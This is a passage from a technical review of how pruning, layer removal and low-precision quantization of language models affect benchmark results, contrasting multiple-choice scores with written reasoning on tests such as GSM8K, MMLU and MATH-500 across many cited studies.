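Whether this explains the collapse of a pruned model depends on what counts as a step. Mistral-7B's original GSM8K score of 48.4% would correspond to 91% accuracy per step on problems with eight steps, the longest in the benchmark. To push the score below 1%, pruning would have to lower per-step accuracy to 56%, a drop large enough to notice on a single step. If every token counts as a step, the same collapse on a 150-token solution would require a much smaller drop, from 99.5% to 97.0% per token.

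Most tokens are not that critical, however. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026), a quantized model read text that the original model had written, and its preferred next token differed from the original's at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. If such differences were independent, about 94% of 150-token solutions would contain at least one. But Du and colleagues' HumanEval results show that programs can differ in their tokens and still get the same test results nearly every time.

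Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose separate error rates for key tokens, which carry facts or logical decisions, and for the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k · (1 − e_other)^(n−k)

Arbuzov and colleagues cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend strongly on distant context. At that rate, a 150-token solution has about 14 such key tokens. If the error rate on key tokens doubles from 1% to 2% and the other tokens are always right, the model retains 87% of its original success rate. If all 150 tokens were equally critical, as p^n assumes, it would retain only 22%. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured all the quantities in their formula on one benchmark, so the formula is a reasonable objection to p^n but not yet a tested replacement.

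The estimate p^n can be too low, because models can notice and correct their mistakes, or too high, because mistakes can lead to more mistakes. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that matched words to numbers, then one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first turn, but without written reasoning it got fewer than half of the runs entirely right by turn 15. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, the share of fully correct runs would not have fallen below half until turn 69.

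Sinha and colleagues then replaced the models' earlier answers with sets containing a chosen share of wrong ones. The more errors the history contained, the worse the models did on turn 100, even though each turn was graded only on whether it updated the previous total correctly. Larger models had the same problem, but Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also found that errors on repetitive tasks build up faster than p^n predicts. A damaged model that makes more early mistakes may therefore do worse on later steps for that reason alone.

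Some models can still carry out very long chains of steps. With written reasoning, GPT-5 added up 2,176 numbers in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the steps were independent and GPT-5 never corrected itself, that would mean about one error in 9,800 steps. Without written reasoning, even large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage more than six. Writing out the steps therefore gives a model more chances to make errors, but it also makes long calculations possible.

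Newer models still lose accuracy on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests models on writing code for working 3D scenes, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step tasks was about a fifth of its score on short ones. The decline was much smaller when the same model worked through the coding tool Codex CLI, so its size depends partly on how the model is run. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) treats p^n as a useful baseline rather than an established law, and concludes that long runs tend either to go well or to fail completely.

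*Mix-Quant* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests this more directly in compressed models. It compares storing weights and activations in 4 bits only while the model reads its input, only while it writes, and throughout. The scores are averages over five benchmarks with long documents or multi-turn tasks.

| Model | Original | 4-bit reading | 4-bit writing | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 40.4 | 38.3 | 36.7 | 33.6 |
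| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 63.8 | 60.2 | 59.9 | 53.3 |

If errors mattered mainly because the model builds on its own output, low precision should do most of its harm during writing. But Gemma lost almost as much from low precision during reading (3.6 points) as during writing (4.0 points). These tasks give reading errors more chance to do damage, since agents often read tens of times more text than they write. On the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, which have short questions and long solutions, Qwen3-8B fell from 67.8 to 55.3 with 4-bit precision throughout, but only to 66.7 when 4-bit precision was used just for reading. That fits the idea that errors build up as the model writes, but it would also happen if they never built up, because nearly all the computation on such problems is done during writing.

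### Parts of the model that choosing doesn't need

The collapse of written reasoning may instead come from the loss of particular layers or attention heads. Shi and colleagues looked for the layer at which a model selects an option. After each layer, they converted the hidden state into logits and calculated the right option's average lead over the highest-scoring wrong option. The lead went from negative to positive at layer 18 of 32 in Llama3-8B, layer 19 of 32 in Llama2-7B, and layer 30 of 36 in Qwen3-4B.

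Removing layers after that point had little effect on multiple-choice accuracy, while removing earlier ones eventually caused a sudden collapse. The later the right option took the lead, the fewer layers could be removed before accuracy collapsed, with a correlation of −0.96 across models and tasks. Late layers can therefore seem to do little under option scoring, because the right option is already ahead before they run. But Shi and colleagues tested only multiple choice, so their results can't show what late layers contribute to a written answer.

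Song and colleagues found that removing a single layer from LLaMA-3.1-8B lowered HellaSwag scores mainly when the layer was an early one. Removing layer 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B sharply reduced its GSM8K accuracy, by more than 50 points in the worst cases. In layer 35, the model's last, removing a single attention head lowered accuracy by about 60 points for certain heads but made little or no difference for most others.

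Song and colleagues call these "reasoning heads", but a head in the last layer could matter for another reason, such as keeping the output in the right form. A task that requires writing but little reasoning is a useful control. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers from three models, scores on the summarization test XSUM remained largely stable, while GSM8K and HumanEval+ scores dropped sharply at certain layers. Near the sharpest drops, Qwen and Llama still wrote mostly fluent text, which counts against the idea that pruning simply makes models unable to write. The comparison is imperfect, because a badly chosen word is less likely to ruin a summary than a wrong digit is to ruin a calculation.

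The type of question also matters when the format stays the same. When Song and colleagues used option scoring on MathQA, a multiple-choice mathematics test, the middle layers mattered as well as the early ones. But the largest losses were only 6 to 8 points, far smaller than those on GSM8K. If separate components for reasoning were the whole explanation, a mathematics test should have revealed much more of the damage in either format.

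Damage to particular components can also compound over repeated steps. In Shrestha and colleagues' single-digit test, pruning cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 96% to 37%. At those rates, three independent steps would all succeed 88% of the time before pruning and 5% afterwards. The model's actual GSM8K scores were 89.4% and 2.1%. The match is partly luck, since GSM8K problems vary in length and require planning as well as arithmetic, but it shows that a few steps are enough to turn a serious loss of accuracy on each step into near-total failure.

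### Results that would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Few competitors, wide leads | Option scores fall first on questions where the right option is barely ahead | Narrow leads survive as often as wide ones |
| Softmax amplification | Random sampling suffers more than greedy decoding | Greedy decoding suffers just as much |
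| Repeated steps | The loss grows with the length of the solution and is small on one step | A large loss on the first step |
| Separate components | Removing certain parts breaks reasoning even on one step, but leaves easy writing intact | All written tasks of the same length suffer equally |

Some of these mechanisms can't be the whole explanation. Wen and colleagues' pruned model lost nine points under greedy decoding, where softmax can't affect the choice, and Shrestha and colleagues found a large loss on the first token. Neither result shows how much each mechanism contributes when a model fails at a long problem.

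One experiment could separate several of these explanations. A researcher would give the damaged model a correct partial solution written by the original model and ask only for the next step, with and without a list of possible answers. If the damaged model fails mainly because it builds on its own mistakes, it should do almost as well as the original. If it has lost components that it needs for reasoning, it should fail even with a correct start. If the right step has only dropped a few places in its ranking, it should choose that step when given the list.

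*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) comes close to this at the level of single tokens. It compares a 3-bit model with the original on MATH-500 problems, giving both the same text at every step. Their predictions differed most where the 3-bit model wrote words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively", which often open a new line of reasoning. The damage was therefore very uneven across tokens, whereas p^n assumes a constant p. But a different choice at "Wait" may make the solution longer rather than wrong, and comparing probabilities doesn't measure whether the next step was correct.

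## Removing layers, heads and weights

In 2024, *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (Gromov and colleagues) and *ShortGPT* (Men and colleagues) found that models could lose many of their deeper layers with little effect on multiple-choice scores. Shrestha and colleagues report that pruned models in this line of work kept over 80% of their accuracy on such tests after losing 20–25% of their layers, but that the results did not carry over reliably to GSM8K. ShortGPT's rule for choosing layers, Block Influence, compares the numbers entering a layer with the numbers leaving it and deletes the layers that change them least, regardless of whether the model can still write.

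Some pruning research still relies on multiple choice throughout. *Task-aware Block Pruning with Output Distribution Signals for Large Language Models* (Jo, Ko and colleagues, 2026) chooses which blocks to delete by measuring how each one changes the model's certainty about multiple-choice options, and its main comparison uses seven multiple-choice tests. One rival method in that comparison removed a quarter of the attention and MLP layers from LLaMA-3-8B. The calculation of the pruned model's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts existing text, returned an invalid number. The model still averaged 56.1% on the seven tests, against 76.5% for the original. Guessing would give about 39%, because four of the tests have only two options, so the pruned model kept 73% of the original's raw score but only 45% of its lead over guessing.

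### Which layers Mistral can spare

In separate experiments, He and colleagues removed eight MLP layers and eight attention layers from Mistral-7B. They gave each version five tests scored on its choice among given options and five that required written answers. The written tests included NQ-Open (short factual questions), NarrativeQA (questions about stories) and MBPP (short Python programs).

| Test | Original | 8 attention layers removed | 8 MLP layers removed |
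|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.1 | 62.0 | 59.1 |
| Average of five option-scored tests | 69.3 | 69.8 | 64.3 |
| GSM8K | 48.4 | 36.2 | 0.0 |
| NQ-Open | 27.9 | 20.9 | 2.0 |
| NarrativeQA | 16.3 | 9.6 | 2.0 |
| MBPP | 13.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| HumanEval | 4.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Without the eight MLP layers, the model could hardly write a correct answer to anything. It did almost as badly on NQ-Open, where a right answer may be a single name, as on GSM8K, where it scored zero. Since a model that can't write even a name would also be unable to write out a calculation, the GSM8K score is weak evidence about reasoning in particular.

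Removing the attention layers did less damage, partly because they hold only about 4% of the model's parameters, compared with 20% for the MLP layers. The average option-scored result did not fall. Scores on GSM8K and NQ-Open both fell to 75% of their original values, so multistep arithmetic was no more fragile than recalling a fact. In this version of Mistral, the damage depended on whether the model had to choose an answer or write one, rather than on whether the task tested knowledge or reasoning. Programming may be an exception, since the MBPP score fell almost to zero. HumanEval provides little further evidence, because the original model solved only about eight of the 164 problems.

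Some option-scored tests did reveal damage. On WinoGrande, where each question has two options, accuracy fell from 78.8% to 71.1% without the MLP layers. After correction for chance, that is 73% retention, compared with 90% before correction.

The number of layers a model can do without also varies. He et al. gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a word problem about someone who sells 48 clips in April and half as many in May. With four attention layers or four MLP layers removed, the model still explained correctly that the total was 72. With eight MLP layers removed, its answer included "first you and your a year and then the second". With eight attention layers removed, it soon produced stray digits and symbols, whereas Mistral could still solve over a third of GSM8K after losing the same number.

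A layer can matter little for one use and a great deal for another. He and colleagues repeated the removals on E5-Mistral, a version of Mistral that turns texts into lists of numbers so that a search program can match questions with documents. Its average search score fell from 58.9 to 53.4 when they removed eight attention layers, but only to 56.8 when they removed eight MLP layers. Removing MLP layers therefore hurt search less, although Mistral could barely write without them.

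### Measuring from chance

In *UNICOMP*, von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) compared many more ways of shrinking a model, using LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They set half the weights to zero with Wanda, the method in Wen and colleagues' experiment, or with SparseGPT, which also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate. In the "2:4" versions, two of every four neighbouring weights are zero, which lets some chips run the model faster. They also tested quantized models and distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate the original.

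Two of the distilled models come from Nvidia's Minitron project. Minitron-Depth has half of LLaMA's layers, while Minitron-Width has more layers than that, but narrower ones. The third, Low-Rank Clone, is a smaller model distilled from Qwen.

Von Rad and colleagues calculate retention from raw scores. Correcting MMLU for chance substantially changes some of the comparisons. All figures in the table are retention percentages.

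| Model and method | MMLU, raw | MMLU, above chance | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, Wanda | 66 | 43 | 25 | 25 |
| LLaMA, SparseGPT | 79 | 64 | 48 | 28 |
| LLaMA, Wanda 2:4 | 45 | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Depth | 99 | 99 | 39 | 19 |
| LLaMA, Minitron-Width | 94 | 91 | 67 | 41 |
| LLaMA, AWQ (4-bit) | 100 | 100 | 95 | 73 |
| LLaMA, GPTQ (4-bit) | 100 | 100 | 93 | 66 |
| LLaMA, SmoothQuant (8-bit) | 96 | 93 | 95 | 80 |
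| Qwen, Wanda | 93 | 90 | 87 | 56 |
| Qwen, Wanda 2:4 | 76 | 63 | 45 | 12 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 90 | 85 | 74 | 21 |
| Qwen, AWQ (4-bit) | 99 | 98 | 100 | 96 |

Part of the apparent resilience of the pruned LLaMA models comes from guessing. The 2:4 version retained 45% of its raw MMLU score and only 6% of its GSM8K score, but its MMLU score was just 27.6% on a test where guessing gives 25%, so it had lost nearly all its ability on both tests. With ordinary Wanda pruning, correcting for guessing lowers MMLU retention from 66% to 43%, which is still above the 25% retained on GSM8K. Even without the correction, the damage was visible on MMLU, because a developer would hardly overlook a fall from 61.4% to 40.6%.

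The problem is even clearer on GPQA-Diamond, where the original LLaMA scored 33.3% and the Wanda version scored 23.3%, which is no better than guessing but still gives a raw retention of 70%. Von Rad and colleagues suggest that GPQA held up better than the other reasoning tests because it is multiple choice, but the guessing floor alone can account for this result. The floor also inflates their overall reasoning score, which averages retention on GSM8K, MATH-500 and GPQA. That score is 40% for the Wanda model and would be 25% without GPQA.

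MMLU was also the worst affected of the five multiple-choice tests in their knowledge score. The Wanda model's average retention across all five was 84% before correction and 72% after. A developer who relied on the easier tests, such as HellaSwag, would therefore have seen much less damage than one who looked at MMLU.

For pruned Qwen, the gap between multiple-choice and written scores depends on the written test. The Wanda version kept 90% of its MMLU score above chance and nearly as much of its GSM8K score (87%), but only 56% of its MATH-500 score. GSM8K and MATH-500 both require written solutions, so format can't explain why they differ. MATH-500 problems are harder, so a loss of ability is more likely to cause a wrong answer, and they often need longer solutions, which give errors more chances to build up.

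Quantization did far less harm than heavy pruning. On LLaMA, 4-bit AWQ left MMLU almost unchanged and lowered GSM8K by about 3.5 points. MATH-500 accuracy fell from 30.2% to 22.0%, a loss that is probably real because the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. With GPTQ, it fell slightly further, to 19.8%. On Qwen, all three quantization methods kept at least 95% on both written tests. Careful quantization can therefore reduce accuracy on hard problems while barely changing MMLU, but this loss did not appear clearly in both models.

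### The case of Minitron

Guessing can't explain the gap between Minitron-Depth's MMLU and GSM8K results, because the model kept 99% of its above-chance MMLU score but only 39% of its GSM8K score. Relying on MMLU can also lead a developer to choose a model that is worse at multistep reasoning. Minitron-Depth beat Minitron-Width on MMLU by 60.9% to 58.0% but scored only 30.0% on GSM8K, compared with 51.6% for Minitron-Width. Both models had been through the same distillation procedure.

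The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. Shrestha and colleagues point out that Nvidia released Minitron-Depth without the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. The LLaMA model that von Rad and colleagues used as the original had apparently received such training. Some of the difference on GSM8K may therefore come from the missing instruction training rather than the missing layers.

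Shrestha and colleagues' test partly addresses this. They trained Minitron-Depth on responses to general instructions, after which it scored 23.9% on GSM8K. They report that it retained 49.2% of the original score, which implies an original score of about 48.6%. The instruction-trained LLaMA scored 79.3%, so they must have used a different baseline, presumably LLaMA before instruction training. Even against this lower baseline, Minitron-Depth kept only about half of the GSM8K score, although it had learned from its unpruned teacher on about 94 billion tokens of text.

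Nvidia reported better results after further training on mathematics, code and human preferences. Minitron is therefore evidence that distillation on general text may not restore reasoning, but it doesn't rule out that other training could.

### Multiple choice isn't one kind of test

Von Rad and colleagues also used BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions designed to reveal social bias. Each question has three options, so guessing gives about 33%. The original LLaMA scored 79.2%, the Wanda version 50.5% and Minitron-Depth 44.0%. After correction for chance, Minitron-Depth kept 23% of the original's BBQ score, a smaller share than it kept on GSM8K.

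SmoothQuant, the 8-bit method, is an even clearer exception. LLaMA kept 95% of its GSM8K score but only 51% of its above-chance score on BBQ. A developer who tested only written mathematics would have missed this loss. Multiple-choice questions can evidently expose damage when they depend on an ability that the alteration has harmed.

Perplexity, which also doesn't require the model to generate text, can mislead too. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Qwen3-32B with SparseGPT, perplexity rose only from 7.0 to 7.9, but the GSM8K score fell from 71.7% to 0.8%. Pruning with Wanda raised perplexity more, to 8.7, but left the GSM8K score at 72.6%. These results call for some caution because the unpruned Qwen3-32B scored well below Qwen3-14B, which suggests that the test setup didn't suit the larger model.

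Across the smaller Qwen3 models, pruning did less damage as size increased. When Wanda removed half the weights, retention on GSM8K was 12% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters, 18% at 1.7 billion, 68% at 4 billion and 88% at 14 billion. A result from a small model may therefore greatly overstate how much the same amount of pruning would harm a large one.

The location of the missing weights seems to matter less, according to another experiment by von Rad and colleagues. They made four versions of LLaMA, each with 9.6% of the model's weights set to zero, all in the attention layers, the MLP layers, the first half of the model or the second half. The knowledge score stayed between 93% and 97% in all four versions, while the reasoning score fell to between 10% and 21%. Taken at face value, this is the largest gap in the study, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results, in which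 removing half of all the weights left a reasoning score of 40%. Instruction-following scores also fell to between 27% and 40%, so some answers may have failed because they weren't in the expected form.

### Better sample text as a partial remedy

The sample text that Wanda and SparseGPT use to choose which weights to remove usually comes from C4, a collection of ordinary web pages. Von Rad and colleagues suspected that using C4 favoured factual knowledge over reasoning, so they replaced it with training problems from GSM8K, MATH and ARC-Challenge. The table gives raw accuracy for SparseGPT-pruned models.

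| Model | Sample text | MMLU | HellaSwag | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Web pages | 48.3 | 71.7 | 36.9 | 8.4 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | Reasoning problems | 56.9 | 70.9 | 55.0 | 12.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Web pages | 66.7 | 75.4 | 74.9 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reasoning problems | 66.1 | 71.1 | 80.1 | 59.0 |

The gains are large for a change that requires no retraining. Von Rad and colleagues offer a broader explanation for them, which is that developers have long judged compression methods by tests such as MMLU and ARC and may in effect have tuned the methods to preserve what those tests measure.

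The Qwen results support this idea, since MATH-500 improved by about 16 points while MMLU barely changed. The LLaMA results fit it less well. The new sample text raised retention on GSM8K from 48% to 72%, but it also raised MMLU retention above chance from 64% to 88%, so the gap between the two tests stayed the same. Wen and colleagues saw a similar result when they switched to multilingual sample text.

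The sample problems also came from the same collections as the tests, though from the training portions. The gains might be smaller on reasoning tasks that look different, such as programming or planning.

The same change had a strange effect on quantized models. When von Rad and colleagues used reasoning problems to calibrate AWQ on Qwen, accuracy dropped from 79.6% to 54.7% on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test, but fell by only two points on GSM8K, which tests written arithmetic. Usually the arithmetic score falls more.

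### How far training can repair the damage

Engineers rarely use a heavily pruned model without retraining it. Shrestha and colleagues used Block Influence to choose a quarter of the layers to remove from each of several models. They then trained the pruned models on responses that the unpruned versions had written to about 90,000 general prompts. The next table gives retention in percent. MBPP+ is a stricter version of MBPP, and in XSUM, the model writes a very short summary of a news article.

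| Model | Seven multiple-choice tests | GSM8K | MBPP+ | XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 90.3 | 75.8 | 39.0 | 75.4 |
| Gemma2-2B | 85.9 | 25.9 | 29.8 | 87.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.1 | 39.5 | 71.5 | 6.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.5 | 32.9 | 39.8 | 86.1 |

Training on the original model's own responses worked much better than training on ready-made responses. But in every model, the multiple-choice average recovered further than GSM8K did.

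These averages of raw scores hide a large drop in Qwen's MMLU accuracy, from about 74% to 40%. Qwen kept 31% of its original margin above chance on MMLU, almost the same as its retention on GSM8K. Its average stayed high because it kept most of its raw scores on easier tests, some with only two options.

How well MMLU reflects damage to written reasoning can depend on how engineers choose which layers to remove. Besides Block Influence, Shrestha and colleagues tried a greedy rule that repeatedly removes the layer whose removal lowers a benchmark score the least. After recovery training, Qwen kept 55% of its above-chance MMLU score with this rule and 58% of its GSM8K score. When they removed the last seven layers instead, it kept 60% on MMLU but only 15% on GSM8K. Someone choosing by MMLU would therefore have picked the version that was worst at written arithmetic. The average of all seven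 multiple-choice tests would have been a better guide in this case, because it ranked that version last.

Further training did not fully restore the lost performance. For the Block Influence version of Qwen, Shrestha and colleagues increased the training data about tenfold, to a million responses. Retention on GSM8K rose from 33% to 54%, but fell from 40% to 26% on MBPP+ and from 86% to 72% on XSUM. Average retention on the written tests rose only from 46.8% to 48.0%. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K raised Qwen's retention from 33% to 42% and Mistral's from 40% to 61%, although Mistral's score dropped sharply if the training went on too long.

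In a separate experiment, pruned models were trained directly for the test. The unpruned models wrote eight solutions to each GSM8K training problem, and the pruned models learned from these solutions with all their weights free to change.

| Model | Original | Pruned | Best after GSM8K training | Correct training solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 0.9% | 51.5% | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 2.1% | 65.2% | 94.3% |
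| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | not given | 11.3% | 42.6% |

The partial recovery is impressive for models that had almost stopped solving problems, but all three remained far below the originals. Shrestha and colleagues consider this setting especially favourable and conclude that the choice of general training data can't explain the gap. Faulty solutions can't explain it for Qwen and LLaMA either, because most of the solutions they learned from were correct, whereas Mistral's were mostly wrong.

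However, training on GSM8K didn't work best for every model. LLaMA reached 51.5% on GSM8K that way but 60.1% after training on general responses, so 51.5% is not an upper limit on what it could recover. Mistral also did better with general responses, at about 18%. Varied text may repair damage that a narrow set of arithmetic problems leaves in place, and Shrestha and colleagues do not claim that recovery is impossible.

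Removing fewer layers avoids much of the problem but gives a smaller speedup. LLaMA kept 93% of its GSM8K score after losing only two layers, chosen by Block Influence. Removing about a tenth of the layers made the models roughly 8–13% faster, while removing a quarter made them about 30% faster. Given these tradeoffs, layer removal is a poor choice for a developer who needs written reasoning.

### Arithmetic and brackets

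The earlier single-digit test showed that pruned Qwen often failed to calculate even when it had to produce only one token. Other models also lost accuracy. Across three models with a quarter of their layers removed, average accuracy on these sums fell from 72.5% to 29%, and recovery training raised it only to 51.1%. LLaMA recovered best, reaching 50%, compared with 60% before pruning. In the Minitron case, removing half the layers reduced accuracy from 58% to 13%, and it stayed well below the original level after distillation and further training.

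Shrestha and colleagues also ran the test on 200 sums after removing one layer at a time. In LLaMA, removing layers near the middle caused large losses, and the same layers tended to matter for GSM8K. This overlap is good evidence that poor arithmetic contributes to the failures on word problems, though it can't show what share of those failures poor arithmetic causes.

In one of their examples, a pruned model had to work out how many eggs a flock of chickens lays each week. Its plan was sound, and it correctly calculated that there were 32 chickens, but it then wrote that 32 × 6 was 364 instead of 192.

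Writing a program involves different small steps, such as closing each bracket with the matching symbol. One pruned model wrote `arr[n - 1 - i)`, closing a square bracket with a round one, so the program couldn't run. Removing layer 23 from Qwen made mistakes like this much more common.

To test the skill directly, Shrestha and colleagues made 200 Python expressions, each missing only its final closing bracket. Qwen supplied the right bracket 85% of the time before pruning, 40% after losing seven layers and 49.5% after recovery training. Guessing among round, square and curly brackets would be right about a third of the time, so the pruned model had lost most of this ability.

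Like the arithmetic test, this one required only a single symbol as the answer and gave no options, so it has the same strengths and limits.

### Single layers and single heads

Removing one component at a time shows more precisely what a model needs. Song and colleagues found that switching off a single attention head in the last layer of Qwen3-8B could lower its GSM8K score by about 60 points. The model's attention heads work in groups that share some of their computation, and heads in the same group produced similar losses. This suggests that the model depends on a few groups rather than on one exceptional head.

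These heads may matter for the form of the answer rather than for the reasoning, but one result is mild evidence that the problem isn't only formatting. Song and colleagues ran the single-layer tests with one worked example in the prompt and again with four. The extra examples raised the original model's score, but removing the same layers still caused sharp drops. If the removals had only disrupted formatting, the extra examples should have helped.

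Written reasoning may also depend on different layers in different models, so an engineer can't safely assume that layers one model can do without are expendable in another. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, with worked reasoning in the prompt, removing early and middle layers caused the largest drops on GSM8K, which reached 60 points or more. A version of LLaMA distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model started from a higher score and was slightly more robust to the removal of deep layers, but it remained vulnerable to the removal of early and middle ones.

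Song and colleagues also looked for heads that specialize in retrieval, which means finding a given item in stored or supplied information. In their test, the model had to find the value for a given key, and they graded it by option scoring. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, removing one of the first few layers lowered accuracy by up to 80 points, while removing a later layer hardly mattered. The older LLaMA-1 7B also depended on some middle layers, so they switched off the heads in layers 8 and 10 one by one. Switching off any of a few heads in layer 8 lowered accuracy by up to 5 points, and the effect was weaker in layer 10.

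The difference between 5 and 60 points does not show that retrieval is spread over many heads while reasoning depends on a few, because the two experiments used different models, layers, tasks and grading methods. Song and colleagues also used option scoring for retrieval, so a model could have lost the ability to write the value while still preferring it to the alternatives. A fair comparison would require switching off the same heads in one model and testing both retrieval and arithmetic with option scoring and written answers.

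Song and colleagues found that putting supporting evidence in the prompt helped a damaged model answer science questions. LLaMA-3.1-8B was more accurate with the evidence than without it, and its accuracy usually fell less when they removed a layer, especially a middle or deep one.

### Summaries after pruning

In Shrestha and colleagues' single-layer tests, XSUM scores held up except when removing a layer made a model's writing degenerate in general. This seems to support the view that pruning harms reasoning more than writing.

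Their tests with several layers removed don't support such a simple rule. After recovery training, Gemma and Qwen kept over 85% of their scores on XSUM, a summarization benchmark, but Mistral kept only 6.6%, far less than it kept on GSM8K or MBPP+. LLaMA with just its last two layers removed kept 87% of its score on GSM8K, which tests multistep arithmetic, but only 4% of its XSUM score, even after recovery training.

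A very low XSUM score doesn't always mean that a model has lost the ability to summarize. Shrestha and colleagues trained the same pruned LLaMA twice, changing only the source of the training responses. It kept 6.8% of its XSUM score when trained on the dataset's original responses and 75.4% when trained on responses from the unpruned LLaMA. The same layers were missing in both cases, so the training must account for much of the difference. It may have changed the length or style of the summaries, or when the model stopped writing.

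Stable summary scores can also be misleading. *On the Utility and Factual Reliability of Pruned Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) examines models with some experts removed, using two common measures of summary quality. ROUGE-L counts words that appear in the same order in the summary and a reference text, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare their meanings. For news summaries, both scores stayed within 2% of their original level until more than 62.5% of the experts were gone.

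Factual errors increased much sooner. With 37.5% of its experts removed, GPT-OSS had a hallucination rate of 11.1%, up from 1.3%. Qwen3.6's rate rose later, reaching 12.2% with 62.5% removed, up from 2.7%. At that level of pruning, models also tended to repeat themselves, even though their ROUGE-L and BERTScore results had barely changed. A written test can therefore miss serious damage if it scores resemblance to a reference text without checking the facts.

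## Storing weights at lower precision

The harm from quantization depends largely on how coarse the rounding is. Take a group of weights that range from −0.30 to 0.45. With b bits, the software spaces 2^b values evenly across this range, which makes the gap between neighbouring values

step = (largest weight − smallest weight) / (2^b − 1)

The table shows how this rounding changes a weight of 0.08.

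| Bits | Available values | Step | 0.08 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 | 0.003 | 0.0794 | 0.0006 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.107 | 0.129 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.12 |

Removing one bit roughly doubles the step, and at 2 bits the rounding error for the 0.08 weight is larger than the weight itself. One unusually large weight also makes the rounding worse for its whole group. If the largest weight were 3.00 instead of 0.45, the 4-bit step would grow from 0.05 to 0.22, and the 0.08 weight would be rounded to 0.14. This is why the groups that share a scale factor are small, often 128 weights.

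With weight-only quantization, the model still calculates with 16-bit numbers. Quantizing the activations too lets the chip multiply at low precision. Cache quantization rounds the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for every token so far so the model doesn't have to recompute them. The cache grows with the text, so long reasoning takes a lot of memory, and the model rereads the rounded entries at every later step.

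### Little loss at 8 bits, and often at 4

*Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) measured how much scores fall at each level of precision for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long chain of thought before they answer. The main experiments used four Qwen models that had learned from the written reasoning of a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens per problem on three mathematics tests, the programming test LiveCodeBench and GPQA-Diamond. The table gives the change in average score, in percentage points, with the best method for each setting.

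| Setting | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit weights, activations and cache | +1.0 | +0.9 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| 4-bit weights only | −1.4 | +0.6 | −1.6 | −0.8 |
| 4-bit cache only | −1.3 | −1.7 | −0.1 | 0.0 |
| 3-bit weights only | −10.7 | −4.5 | −2.8 | −3.2 |
| 3-bit cache only | −11.0 | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | −10.3 | −10.4 | −4.5 | −2.3 |

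Using 8-bit weights did no visible harm, even on problems that take thousands of tokens to solve. Liu and colleagues call a drop of up to 1 point lossless and a drop of 3 points or more risky. By that standard, 4-bit weights were lossless in two of the four models and slightly worse in the other two. These figures are a little optimistic, because picking the best method after seeing the scores favors lucky results. They are still strong evidence that careful 4-bit quantization can preserve long written reasoning. Using 3-bit weights is much riskier, especially for small models.

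The damage depends on the method as well as the number of bits. The 7B model originally averaged 63.3%, but with a 4-bit cache it averaged 61.6% using one method and 6.3% using another. Liu and colleagues traced the collapse to a few huge values in the parts of the model that fill the cache, the same problem as the single large weight in the example above. Training history may matter too. With 3-bit weights, QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, lost about 15 points on AIME problems, while the 32B model trained on DeepSeek's reasoning lost about 10.

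Accuracy fell up to four times as much on harder tests such as AIME, a competition for strong secondary school students, as on easier ones. With 4-bit precision throughout, the 32B model lost 4.2 points on AIME, 1.4 on MATH-500 and nothing on GSM8K. The AIME set had only 120 problems, so the drop amounts to five more wrong answers, but Liu and colleagues saw the same trend across the five difficulty levels within MATH-500.

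### Why some 4-bit models lose much more

*Quantization Meets Reasoning* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports losses of up to 70% on the MATH dataset with 4-bit weights. The 70% is relative to the original score of a very small model, which fell from 24.0% to 7.2%, or about 17 points.

| MATH accuracy (%) | Original | AWQ, 4-bit | GPTQ, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.0 | 8.0 | 7.2 |
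| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7 | 25.6 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.3 | 56.0 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.5 | 69.8 | 69.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 50.7 | 46.4 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.9 | 65.7 | 65.9 |

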